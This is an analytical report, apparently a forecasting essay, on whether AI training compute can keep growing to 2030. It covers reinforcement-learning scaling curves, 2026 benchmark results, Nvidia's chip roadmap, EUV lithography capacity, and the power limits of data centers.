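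On these figures, the gain from another 1,600x of compute depends heavily on how developers use it. In pre-training, it would equal about 1.6 past GPT generations, if there were enough data. If a developer that already splits compute equally between pre-training and reinforcement learning put the whole increase into reinforcement learning, its reinforcement learning compute would grow about 3,200x, equal to a little over half a generation. That would still be enough to raise the score on a benchmark like AIME by more than 50 points, and a great deal of useful work might lie in that range.

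### How firm the slope is

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that Ord estimates slopes from a few points on charts whose compute axes had no numbers. A later version of the o1 charts labels the axes and confirms the 100-fold range, which partly answers the objection. But there are still few data points, nearly all from one company.

The more serious objection is that better training methods can change the slope. Epoch AI cites an experiment in which a newer method had more than twice the slope of a common older one. If frontier developers achieved the same improvement over o1's method, the 10,000x in Ord's comparison would fall to about 100x, no worse than inference. OpenAI had little reason to use reinforcement learning efficiently when it was a tiny share of the budget, and training tasks have probably improved since.

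The experiment comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on it. They fitted each training run to an S-shaped curve:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid/*C*)^*B*)

*R* is the share of problems solved, *R*₀ is the share at the start, and *A* is the ceiling that the model approaches as reinforcement-learning compute *C* grows. *C*mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and *B* controls how steeply the curve rises. If *B* is 1, the model has made 91% of the possible gain at ten times *C*mid, and the next tenfold increase in compute adds only eight percentage points of that gain.

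Khatri and colleagues found that most changes to the reinforcement learning method affected how fast a model reached its performance ceiling, but some raised the ceiling itself. Storing numbers more precisely in one layer of the network raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% of problems solved. Larger models also had higher ceilings, so pre-training and reinforcement learning partly depend on each other.

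The team predicted a run of 100,000 chip-hours well from its first 50,000. That is useful, but it extrapolates by only a factor of two, and repeating the past five years of compute growth requires a factor of 1,600. The curves also assume a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems, so their ceilings don't show that reinforcement learning in general is about to stop working. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) tests predictions one or two orders of magnitude ahead and says the field still lacks the guiding principles that pre-training has.

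Epoch AI also disputes that long reasoning will stay expensive. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch estimates that the cost of a given ability generally falls by very roughly 5x to 10x a year. Reaching a new level of ability for the first time would still be expensive.

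### Whether training on checkable problems generalizes

Reinforcement learning could make a model much better at mathematics but little better at anything else. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* by training two open models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many tasks from other fields one model got better and the other got worse.

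The researchers also gave the models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. On most mathematics tests, the trained models did better than the originals with one attempt but solved fewer problems with 1,024. Training had made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve, but they no longer solved some that they had previously solved only occasionally. On a planning task called BoxNet, where success was rare before training, the Qwen model's score rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

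In an analysis of the Qwen model's written reasoning, the original model used an average of 3.24 different strategies per question in 16 attempts, and the trained model used 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that the original had not tried on that question. The original might have found some of those strategies with more attempts, so this doesn't prove that training created them.

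Cheng and colleagues' results show that the choice of training problems affects which abilities improve, so total FLOP is a poor predictor of how broad the gains will be. But they trained models with 12 and 14 billion parameters for only 200 steps, far less than a frontier developer would use, so their results don't show that large-scale training on many kinds of task would also fail to generalize.

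### What the 2026 scores can show

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions. People can solve all of them. The April 2026 revision of the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.50% as the best score at the test's March launch. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports 62.7% for Astra with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The foundation treats this as the like-for-like figure.

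AI models also saturated FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of that benchmark, within about a year. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), the best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. Astra later scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem no AI had solved, after which Epoch declared the tier saturated. Epoch had corrected the set and cut it from 50 problems to 43 between the two scores, so they are not exactly comparable, but these changes can't explain a rise that large.

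Broader measures also kept rising. Epoch's Capabilities Index, which puts results from many tests on one scale, has gained about 14 points a year at the frontier since September 2024. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Astra in September 2026, it gained about 16 points a year. METR's time horizons, which measure the length of software tasks that models can complete, grew quickly until they exceeded what the tests could measure.

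These results show that progress had not stalled by 2025, but we can't tell from them how much of it came from added training compute. Astra's total training compute is undisclosed, and developers also changed their methods, their data and how long models reason. On the day of its launch, Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with a different harness, which included context-management features designed by OpenAI. The trained model was the same, so the extra 37 points came entirely from how it was run.

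The index can't separate the causes either. Cunningham and colleagues equate 6.5 points with a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency. At that rate, 14 to 16 points a year correspond to a 9- to 12-fold yearly rise in effective compute, close to the 12x from multiplying Todd's two growth rates. But unusually good new methods could produce the same gain in a year with no growth in physical compute. To isolate the effect of compute, a developer would have to train models of very different sizes with the same methods and data mix and give them the same inference budget. No developer has published such a comparison for 2026 frontier models.

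### The case for a different kind of system

Some critics expect language models to keep improving on tests without ever becoming AGI. LeCun told the French outlet Alliancy in September 2026 that these models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. According to *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, he thinks AGI may come from another kind of deep learning, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else.

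A common argument for this view is that people learn from far less experience than AI systems do. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, an essay from November 2025, cites AlphaStar, which practiced for the equivalent of 60,000 years to reach StarCraft's top league. Even a person who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have practiced for only 23 years, so the essay concludes that people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster.

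The comparison does not account for people's prior knowledge. A beginner already understands maps, armies and goals from evolution and years of ordinary life, while AlphaStar started with only recordings of human games. Language models also begin a new task with much prior knowledge, so AlphaStar's ratio is weak evidence of how much data they need.

The essay's point about change is harder to answer. Professionals who played AlphaStar repeatedly could study its habits and adjust, but the finished program could not learn from them. Today's language models can use information from earlier in a session, but their parameters normally stay fixed during use. An employee who has spent a year at a company has learned things about its customers and failed projects that nobody wrote down. Critics call the ability these models lack continual learning. The essay adds that some work, such as psychotherapy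 or private negotiations, is rarely recorded, so a system that needs thousands of examples to train on may never get them.

ARC-AGI-3 tests something close to this, since its environments are new to the system, and the rise to 62.7% weakens the claim that current methods barely improve at adapting. But it only tests adaptation within a short game, so success doesn't show that a system could keep learning on the job for months. Notes and longer memory might be enough for many jobs. In one of the 2030 scenarios that the International AI Safety Report considers plausible, the difficulty of continual learning slows progress, and in another, developers overcome it by extending existing methods.

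If AGI does need a new method, it may not need much more compute. *Foom & Doom 1* argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that researchers have yet to discover, and it treats the human brain as proof that this core exists. It also argues that a system built on this core would need very little training compute by today's standards. One rough estimate puts the brain's computation over a lifetime at 3e23 FLOP, about what GPT-3 took to train. If this view is right, the industry already has enough compute for AGI and lacks only the method.

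More compute could still lead to that idea sooner by allowing more experiments. It would also shorten the time between discovery and use. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* notes that five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and attributes most of that time to scaling up. A developer that found a better design in 2030 could train it at large scale almost immediately.

To estimate how long the discovery will take, the essay uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something is likely to last about as long again as it already has. If *a* years have passed since the last comparable advance, the chance of another within *t* years is *t*/(*a* + *t*). The transformer is nine years old, so the formula gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine.

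That calculation depends on which past advances count, and an advance as important as the transformer might not be the one AGI requires. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar uncertainty about AI systems that do research. These systems might become very good at raising benchmark scores but remain poor at finding methods that let models learn efficiently in new environments. They might also come across such a method while trying to raise a score.

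## What chip roadmaps and chip factories can deliver by 2030

Worldwide compute grows when designers make each chip faster and when factories make more chips. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, announces its designs years in advance, so chip speed is fairly easy to forecast up to 2028. Making more chips depends on factories that take years to build and on a machine that only one company sells.

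### Nvidia's plans to 2028

GIXtools' *Nvidia details its GPU, CPU, and system roadmap* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced the company's chips for the next three years in March 2025. A year later, Jon Peddie Research described the racks planned for Rubin Ultra, and Andreadis's *NVIDIA updates roadmap, with new details on its next-gen GPU 'Feynman'* added details about the chip planned to follow Rubin Ultra.

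| Chip | Planned shipping date | Main announced change |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell Ultra | Second half of 2025 | Faster four-bit arithmetic than Blackwell |
| Rubin | Second half of 2026 | About three times the speed of Blackwell Ultra |
| Rubin Ultra | 2027 | Racks of 144 chips instead of 72 |
| Feynman | 2028 | Vertically stacked silicon and custom memory |

Chips reach large-scale use much later than they are announced. Huang gave Rubin's specifications in March 2025. In March 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced that the seven chips of the Rubin platform were in full production. The first systems shipped in August 2026, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars* (August 2026). In a March 2026 podcast interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel said he expected Rubin to reach very high volume only in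 2027. Patel runs SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data on the chip supply chain.

If Feynman ships on schedule in 2028 and takes as long to reach high volume as earlier generations did, developers will have large numbers of the chips in 2029. They would then need several months to train a model, so Feynman is probably the last generation that will matter much for models released by the end of 2030.

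Google, Amazon and AMD also design AI chips, but their planned output can't simply be added to Nvidia's because they share manufacturing capacity. Google's seventh-generation TPU and Amazon's Trainium 3 use the same 3-nanometer process as Rubin, and TSMC in Taiwan makes all three. According to Patel, Google agreed to sell a million TPUs to Anthropic, then saw demand for its own models jump and asked TSMC for more. TSMC replied that it was sold out and could add perhaps 5 to 10% in 2026. Patel also says TSMC would rather give AMD capacity for ordinary processors than for AI chips, because it expects steadier demand for them. A better AMD or Google chip could increase total compute only by getting more from each wafer, since it wouldn't increase the number of wafers TSMC can make.

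### What a headline gain contains

Jon Peddie Research reports that Huang presented Rubin as the result of a 40-million-fold increase in compute over ten years. That is 5.8x a year, far faster than the speed of a single chip has grown.

The table gives speeds in petaFLOP (1e15 FLOP) per second for one package, the unit that plugs into a server. A package holds memory and one or more dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing.

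| Package | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 0.31 | – | – |
| H100 (2022) | 1 | 2 | – |
| Blackwell (4-bit figure for Ultra, 2025) | 1 to 2 | – | 20 |
| Rubin (2026) | about 5 | 17 | 50 |

The 16-bit figures for Blackwell and Rubin are rough numbers Patel gave in the interview. The 4-bit figures are StorageReview's rack totals divided by the 72 packages in each rack. Rubin's 8-bit figure is the rack total Nvidia announced in 2025, also divided by 72.

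Rubin's 4-bit speed is 160 times the A100's 16-bit speed. With 16-bit arithmetic on both chips, the gain is 16x over about six years, or 1.59x a year. Rubin has two dies per package and the A100 had one, so the gain per die is 8x, or about 1.4x a year. This is very close to the 1.41x a year that Epoch AI found for the chips used in large training runs since 2018.

The remaining factor of ten comes mostly from using fewer bits per number. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so the circuits that multiply 4-bit numbers are much smaller and more of them fit on a die. Finished models still work fairly well with such coarse numbers, but training is more sensitive to rounding errors. Glenn Lockwood, who writes about supercomputers, thinks the 4-bit figure also assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. If he's right, a developer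 whose calculations can't use the shortcut would get less than the stated speed.

Comparing Blackwell Ultra with Rubin at the same precision removes most of these complications. StorageReview lists 1.44 exaFLOP (1e18 FLOP) per second at 4-bit precision for a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra packages and 3.6 for a rack of 72 Rubin packages, a gain of 2.5x. Both racks have two dies per package, so the gain comes from the finer manufacturing process and the chip's design, not from extra dies or a larger rack.

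Rubin's yearly rate of improvement depends on which chip it is compared with. Blackwell Ultra came out about a year before Rubin, but it was an upgrade of the original Blackwell, which was about a year older. SemiAnalysis put Blackwell Ultra's 4-bit speed at over 50% more than the original's, so 4-bit speed has risen at least 3.75x from the original Blackwell to Rubin. At 16 bits, Patel's rough figures imply a rise of about 2.5x from the faster Blackwell, or 1.6x a year over two years. Rubin is a somewhat larger step than the long-run trend, but much smaller than most of the numbers in its marketing.

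Nvidia also claims that Rubin can train large sparse models with a quarter as many chips and deliver up to ten times as much inference per watt at a tenth of the cost per token. These claims could all be true of particular workloads, but none of them means that a given number of Rubin chips supplies ten times the training compute.

Chip counts can mislead because Nvidia has changed what it counts. In 2025, it planned to call the Rubin rack "NVL144", after its 144 dies. SemiAnalysis pointed out that the rack held 72 packages, the same as the Blackwell rack, so comparing the two racks' names would have wrongly suggested that the number of chips had doubled. Nvidia has since gone back to counting packages, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin Platform And Groq 3 Integration*.

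### Larger racks and faster inference

Large models run on many chips that constantly exchange data. Patel puts the speed of this exchange at tens or hundreds of terabytes per second within a chip, about one terabyte per second between chips in the same rack, and about a tenth of that between racks. A larger rack keeps more of the traffic on fast connections. This is a major reason why Blackwell outperforms its predecessor, Hopper (the H100's generation), by far more than the difference in arithmetic speed. When each user receives 100 tokens a second, Patel puts the performance gap at about 20x for two large open models, although both generations use the same class of manufacturing process.

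The advantage can be even larger when replies have to be very fast. According to a summary of SemiAnalysis tests on the forum SemiWiki, Blackwell racks reach up to about 100 times the throughput of a well-tuned H100 system. Gains like these let a company serve many more users and help with reinforcement learning, in which models spend much of their time generating trial answers. Pre-training gains much less because it processes text in large batches that keep the arithmetic circuits busier.

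Nvidia has also added an inference-only chip, the Groq 3, after buying Groq's assets for $20 billion. The chip's speed is of little use for forecasting training compute.

Later racks will contain more silicon. Dwarkesh Patel, the host of the Patel interview, said that Rubin Ultra would have four dies per package. If Nvidia puts 144 of those packages in a rack, the rack will hold four times as many dies as a Rubin rack. *Nvidia* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2026) describes systems that link several racks, with 576 chips for Rubin Ultra and 1,152 for Feynman. But a rack with four times the silicon also needs about four times the wafers, so a forecaster who counts that rack as a faster product and then adds growth in wafer output counts the same silicon twice.

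Rising chip prices reduce how much compute a budget can buy. Patel's rule of thumb is that Nvidia triples or quadruples performance every two years and raises the price by 50 to 100%. Performance per dollar therefore improves 1.5x to 2.7x in two years, or 1.2x to 1.6x a year, a range that includes Epoch AI's assumption of 1.35x. Buyers sometimes get less. Patel says AI companies were paying up to $2.40 an hour for H100s in early 2026, though the chips were years old and cost about $1.40 an hour to own and run. If newer chips had been plentiful, the price should have fallen to about $1.

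### Dettmers, Fu and the limits of one chip

In December 2025, two researchers reached opposite conclusions about how much further hardware could improve. Tim Dettmers of the Allen Institute for AI published *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. Dan Fu of the cloud company Together AI replied with *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Turck (2026) brought them together a month later in a podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling?*

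Dettmers starts from the fact that computation is physical. A processor has to fetch numbers from memory, work on them and send the results back, so faster arithmetic doesn't help if the data arrives too slowly. In his view, chips have recently improved through changes that designers can make only once, such as switching to lower precision, and these are nearly exhausted. He concludes that one or two years of useful scaling remain.

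The arithmetic on precision supports part of this. Going from 16 bits to 4 took two halvings, and two more would leave only a single bit. Dettmers helped develop methods for running and training models with few bits. His expert judgment, which is not a measurement, was that this research and other efficiency work were hitting diminishing returns. *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (Dettmers, 2026) gives this as part of the reason he left the field in August 2024.

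But Turck's summary makes a stronger claim, that GPUs (the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI) won't improve meaningfully, and Rubin contradicts it. Rubin shipped in 2026 with 2.5 times the speed of Blackwell Ultra at the same precision. Blackwell's advantage over Hopper also shows that engineers can still gain a lot by moving data faster. The one or two years in Dettmers's forecast end in December 2027, before Feynman is due, so evidence from 2026 can't settle the whole forecast. The main changes announced for Rubin Ultra and Feynman involve packaging, memory and connections, which gives him some support.

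Others have also predicted a slowdown. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* attributed almost all past progress to transistor size and the number of cores, and predicted that progress would stop between about 2027 and 2035 as transistors reached their minimum size. John Hennessy (2026), in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, notes that the time between generations of manufacturing processes is growing. He also estimates that AI's demand for compute grows 4x a year, about twice as fast as GPU performance. If so, much of the growth in compute already has to come from making and buying more chips.

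That also limits what follows from Dettmers's argument. If chips stopped getting faster, worldwide compute would still grow as long as factories made more of them, but the growth would require more money and electricity.

Fu replies that developers waste much of the hardware they have. Together AI's *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025), a summary of his essay, says training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often achieve only about 20% utilization, and inference often less than 10%. Engineers commonly consider 35 to 50% healthy, a range Meta reached with Llama 3.1 405B. A developer that went from 20% to 40% would double its useful compute, a one-time gain equal to six months of growth at 4x a year.

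Utilization below 10% in inference is weaker evidence of waste. SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* explains that a chip generating text one token at a time usually spends most of its time waiting for memory, so its utilization is low. Part of what Fu counts as room for improvement is therefore the memory bottleneck that Dettmers describes. Better software does recover some of the lost performance. The same page reports that programmers raised the throughput of an AMD chip running DeepSeek-V4-Pro 110-fold in 26 days. But the first software for a new model is often very poor, so a mature system probably has much less to gain.

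Fu also argues that released models lag behind the hardware. When he wrote, the effect of clusters with more than 100,000 of the newest chips had not yet appeared in publicly available models. AI systems improved greatly in 2026, as he would have predicted, but developers didn't disclose enough about their training hardware to show that these clusters were the reason.

Nesov argues that the lag can be longer than the training run because the first racks of a new generation are too few to serve a larger flagship model to all of a company's users. It makes sense to use them for reinforcement learning first and release the model once there are enough racks to run it. The same will probably happen with Rubin, so models that depend on it may not arrive until well into 2027. A constant lag doesn't change the rate of growth, but it means that some improvement is still to come from chips already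 bought and that chips sold in late 2030 will come too late for a 2030 model.

### From wafers to working chips

A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits layer by layer on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon, and then cuts each wafer into dies. Another plant mounts the processor dies next to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is ordinary memory silicon stacked vertically to deliver data faster. This step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's version is called CoWoS.

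Patel measures output in gigawatts, meaning enough chips to fill a data center with one gigawatt of capacity. For a gigawatt of Rubin chips, he estimates that factories need:

- 55,000 wafers made with the 3-nanometer process
- 6,000 wafers made with the older 5-nanometer process
- 170,000 memory wafers

Memory takes by far the most wafers. HBM needs three to four times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, so switching wafers to HBM removes three to four bits of phone and PC memory for every bit of HBM it adds. Patel says memory prices have already risen sharply and may double or triple again. Nvidia is negotiating three-year supply deals and has become the largest customer of SK Hynix, the largest memory manufacturer.

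Much of the recent growth in AI chips came from moving existing factory capacity away from consumer products. Nvidia is now TSMC's largest customer, and Patel says little of that capacity is left to move. Further growth will require more factories.

Chip factories, or fabs, take two to three years to build, while Amazon has finished data centers in as little as eight months. According to LongPort, Patel considers clean rooms, the dust-free halls that house the machines, the biggest limit on fabs in 2026 and 2027. A fab approved in late 2026 will therefore add little output before 2029.

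TSMC invested about $100 billion over three years, according to a SemiAnalysis figure cited in the interview. Patel says TSMC is cautious because chipmakers have been through many booms that ended in gluts. It prefers customers with steady growth. Nvidia got most of the 3-nanometer capacity by committing earlier than Google and Amazon.

Borecraft's *The AI bottleneck is spreading from chips to substrates, glass, and power* instead names packaging as the main limit in 2026, but gives no capacity figures. Packaging was also the main shortage a few years ago. Patel thinks it is simpler than making the chips and quicker to expand. Packaging could well hold back shipments in 2026 without determining how many chips the industry can make in 2030.

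### How many gigawatts the lithography machines allow

Fabs use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography to draw the finest patterns on a wafer. An EUV machine fires a laser at droplets of tin, which give off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, and a series of mirrors directs that light onto the wafer. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, for $300 million to $400 million each. Patel expects them to be the main limit on AI compute from 2028 or 2029.

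His estimate starts with the number of exposures. A 3-nanometer wafer goes through the EUV machine about 20 times, so 55,000 wafers require 1.1 million exposures. The 5-nanometer and memory wafers bring the total to about 2 million per gigawatt. One machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

75 × 8,760 hours × 0.9 ≈ 590,000 exposures a year

A gigawatt of chips a year therefore takes about 3.4 machines, which Patel rounds to 3.5. Chipmakers already have 250 to 300. He expects ASML to make about 70 more in 2026 and 80 in 2027, rising to about 100 in 2030, which would bring the total to about 700. If all of them were used for AI chips, they could produce 200 gigawatts a year. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants to add a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would take about a quarter of that capacity.

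These are round numbers from a conversation. AI won't get all 700 EUV machines, because chipmakers also need them for phones, PCs and ordinary servers. Machines delivered late in 2030 won't contribute that year, since ASML has to take each one apart, fly it to the customer and put it back together, which takes months. About 600 machines would be in place at the start of 2030, enough for roughly 170 gigawatts. But Patel deliberately ignores improvements in the machines, and ASML has raised their throughput substantially in the past. Newer manufacturing processes could also raise or lower the number of exposures per gigawatt.

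The forecast of 100 machines a year is based mainly on how slowly suppliers are expected to react. Three and a half machines cost about $1.2 billion, while a gigawatt of data center capacity costs about $50 billion, so chip buyers could afford to pay ASML far more to expand. But ASML's supply chain has more than 10,000 suppliers, many of which expect less growth in AI demand than AI companies do. A small group of specialists, mainly at Zeiss, makes the roughly 18 extremely precise mirrors and other optical parts that each machine needs. Even if ASML and its suppliers decided in 2027 to triple production, they would probably struggle to deliver many of the extra machines in time to make chips in 2030.

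Dwarkesh Patel objected that AI companies have found ways around earlier bottlenecks and could use older 7-nanometer fabs, which can make chips without EUV. Blackwell is only a few times faster at 16-bit arithmetic than the 7-nanometer A100. Dylan Patel replied that the gap is much larger in practice, because fewer circuits fit on each older die and more data has to travel between chips. He thinks companies might still use the older fabs if compute becomes valuable enough. He also expects China to have working EUV machines by 2030 but not to make them in quantity. Neither older fabs nor Chinese EUV machines are likely to add much by then, so his estimate is a reasonable but inexact guide to the limit.

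### The range to 2030

An estimate that combines faster chips with more chips depends on AI's share of lithography in 2030. Patel expects the United States to add about 20 gigawatts in 2026, which at 3.5 EUV machines per gigawatt would occupy about a quarter of the world's machines. That fits poorly with his remark that little capacity is left to move from consumer chips to AI, though the worldwide figure for AI is higher than the American one. AI's share in 2030 is therefore a major unknown, so the table covers three cases.

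The calculation starts from the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 and adds 20 gigawatts of chips in 2026. Yearly output then grows at a constant rate to the 2030 level in the table. The calculation assumes that no chips are retired. OpenAI's disclosures imply that a gigawatt added in 2025 contained about 1.04 million H100-equivalents. Average compute per gigawatt across all of OpenAI's capacity grew about 1.25x in 2024 and 1.4x in 2025, so the last two columns assume that the compute in each new gigawatt grows at those yearly rates.

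| Share of EUV capacity used for AI in 2030 | Output in 2030 | Growth in world stock at 1.25x | Growth in world stock at 1.4x |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 50 gigawatts | 21x | 31x |
| Half | 100 gigawatts | 34x | 53x |
| All | 200 gigawatts | 58x | 94x |

The world's stock of AI compute would therefore grow between 21x and 94x in the five years to the end of 2030, or 1.8x to 2.5x a year, well below the 3.3x a year measured since 2022. Even the more recent 2.5x annual growth in sales could not quite last until 2030, because it would require about 230 gigawatts of new chips that year. Patel estimates that the industry could make less than that even if every EUV machine were used to make AI chips.

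The middle row seems the most plausible. AI companies can outbid phone and PC makers for much of the capacity, but probably not all of it, and shortages of memory or clean rooms could keep output lower. Based on the training speeds Nvidia announced for Rubin, switching from 8-bit to 4-bit training could increase compute by about 2x, if developers can do it without losing quality. Faster EUV machines could also raise output.

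These figures cover all the world's chips, but a single training run can grow faster than the total. The 2e29 FLOP run that Epoch AI considered feasible by 2030 would use 400 times as much compute as Grok 4's training run. In the middle row, chips supply a factor of 34 to 53, and longer runs can multiply that by about 1.8 before extending them further stops being worthwhile. The remaining factor of four to seven would have to come from better utilization, lower precision or one developer using a larger share of the world's chips for a single run. For a 1,600x increase, the remaining factor would be 17 to 26.

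## Whether data centers and electricity can keep up

Training AI models requires data centers with enough electricity to run the chips. A site that draws one gigawatt uses as much electricity as about a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. The largest training runs expected by 2030 would each need several gigawatts.

### Epoch AI's forecast of August 2024

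In 2024, Epoch AI studied whether training compute could keep growing about 4x a year until 2030. The researchers considered four possible limits: power, chips, data and communication delay. For each, they estimated how much would be available by 2030 and the largest training run that would allow. They assumed that a run would last two to nine months and that one developer could use 10 to 40% of the supply of power or chips. The ranges below are 80% intervals.

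| Limit | Supply expected by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents for one run | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Communication delay | – | 3e30 to 1e32 |

The researchers concluded that training runs of about 2e29 FLOP were likely to be feasible by 2030, and that power would run short first, followed by chips. The largest runs at the time used about 5e25 FLOP, and six more years of growth at 4x per year would bring them to the same 2e29. So the study found that none of the four limits would clearly break the trend.

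To estimate power demand, the researchers started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 16,000 H100s drawing 27 megawatts. A run of 2e29 FLOP would take 5,000 times as much computation. They expected chips to do four times as much computation per watt by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double that, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the 2030 run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts.

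They expected American data center capacity to grow 15% a year, from 40 gigawatts to 90. Other uses would take 60, leaving 30 for AI. If the largest company had a third of that and put 80% of its share into one training run, the run would have about 8 gigawatts. The estimate was cautious because it assumed that nobody would build more power supply than utilities and independent analysts already forecast.

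Communication delay matters because a model learns from its data in batches. Each batch has to pass through every layer and back, and the next can't start until the chips have exchanged results and updated the parameters. Bigger batches let more chips work at once, but beyond a certain size, enlarging them further adds little, so a very large run needs many batches one after another. Epoch AI calculated that with batches of 60 million tokens, a nine-month run could reach 7e30 FLOP if chips had to communicate between servers, and 6e31 if they communicated only within them. Under the same assumptions, the minimum time grows with roughly the two-thirds power of compute, so a run of 2e29 could finish in one to four weeks if delay were the only limit.

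A training run of 2e29 FLOP would be 400 times the size of Grok 4's, a quarter of the 1,600x needed to repeat the past five years' growth. Reaching that size by the end of 2030 takes growth of only about 3x a year, because Grok 4 was already ahead of the trend of 4x a year that the study extended. So even if Epoch AI is right that scaling will continue, AGI would have to wait until after 2030 if it needs another 1,600x.

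### The four limits in 2026

AI's power supply now looks likely to exceed the 2024 study's central estimate. In a later report with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), Epoch AI considered more than 50 gigawatts of AI capacity plausible in the United States by 2030, compared with 30 in the earlier study. Dylan Patel's figure for 2026 alone is about 20 gigawatts.

The study's assumption that the largest company could devote 80% of its capacity to one training run has held up less well. OpenAI used only about half of its compute for research and training in 2025, and final training runs took about a tenth of its research and development compute in 2024. A company could still give one run a much larger share for a few months. But if the largest company gave a run half its capacity, the run would get 5 of the study's 30 gigawatts, slightly less than the 6 needed for 2e29 FLOP.

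The study's central estimate was 100 million H100-equivalents for a single run. The lowest of the three cases based on lithography capacity still gives a world stock of about 420 million by the end of 2030. At the study's central share of 26%, one run could use about 110 million of them.

Data was the least certain of the four limits, and the low end of its range was already below 2e29 FLOP. A dense model trained with that much compute would need about 800 trillion tokens, and Nesov's sparse design of similar size would need 3,000 trillion. Communication delay now looks less restrictive, because the study assumed eight-chip servers and Nvidia's current racks connect 72 chips.

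### What a 5-gigawatt site could train

The conversion from power to training compute goes through the number of chips a site can run:

training compute = (site power ÷ power per chip) × speed per chip × utilization × running time

An H100 uses 700 watts. Networking, other processors and cooling raise the total to about 1,700 watts per chip, so a 5-gigawatt site could run 2.9 million H100s. If chips in 2030 do four times as much computation per watt, the same site could run the equivalent of 11.8 million. An H100 performs 2e15 FLOP per second at 8-bit precision, so the site could perform 2.4e22 FLOP per second. At 40% utilization for 100 days, it would perform about 8e28 FLOP.

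Epoch AI estimates that a 5-gigawatt campus could supply 7e28 FLOP in a 100-day training run, and it reaches 2e29 FLOP only by extending training to more than 300 days. The table shows how much the result depends on the assumptions. Every row uses 8-bit speeds and assumes that the whole site works on one run.

| Chips | H100-equivalents per gigawatt | Utilization | Days | Training compute | Multiple of Grok 4 |
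|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | 1 million | 30% | 100 | 2.6e28 | 50x |
| Expected in 2030 | 2.4 million | 30% | 100 | 6e28 | 120x |
| Expected in 2030 | 2.4 million | 40% | 100 | 8e28 | 160x |
| Expected in 2030 | 2.4 million | 40% | 260 | 2.1e29 | 420x |

The 260 days in the last row are Epoch AI's 8.6-month estimate of the longest sensible run.

The expected gain in efficiency seems reasonable. At 1,700 watts per H100, a gigawatt supports 0.6 million H100-equivalents, and the capacity OpenAI added in 2025 averaged about one million per gigawatt. Colossus 2 has 1.5 million H100-equivalents and 946 megawatts of power for its computing equipment, which is about 1.3 million per gigawatt if cooling and other overheads add 20%. If efficiency improved by 1.25x a year, the slower of OpenAI's two recent yearly gains, new sites would reach 2.4 million per gigawatt in about two and a half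 years.

Under the assumptions in the last row, a training run with 1,600 times Grok 4's compute, which would match the past increase, would draw about 19 gigawatts. Epoch AI and EPRI forecast that the largest runs will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts in 2030, enough for 340 to 1,350 times Grok 4's compute under the same assumptions.

Their forecast is also about demand. They assume that training compute will keep growing 4x to 5x a year, then divide by expected gains in energy efficiency and run length to get power growth of 2.2x to 2.9x a year. They did not model the limits on power supply in detail, and they warn that the upper end may not be feasible. The forecast of 4 to 16 gigawatts is therefore not evidence that the electricity will be available.

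### Sites that run and sites that are planned

According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months (3.3x a year), while the record for power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024 (2.3x a year). Power has grown more slowly because the computation chips do per watt has grown about 1.4x a year. From 2019 to 2025, the power needed by leading AI supercomputers doubled every year, a trend Epoch AI extrapolated to 9 gigawatts for the largest one in 2030.

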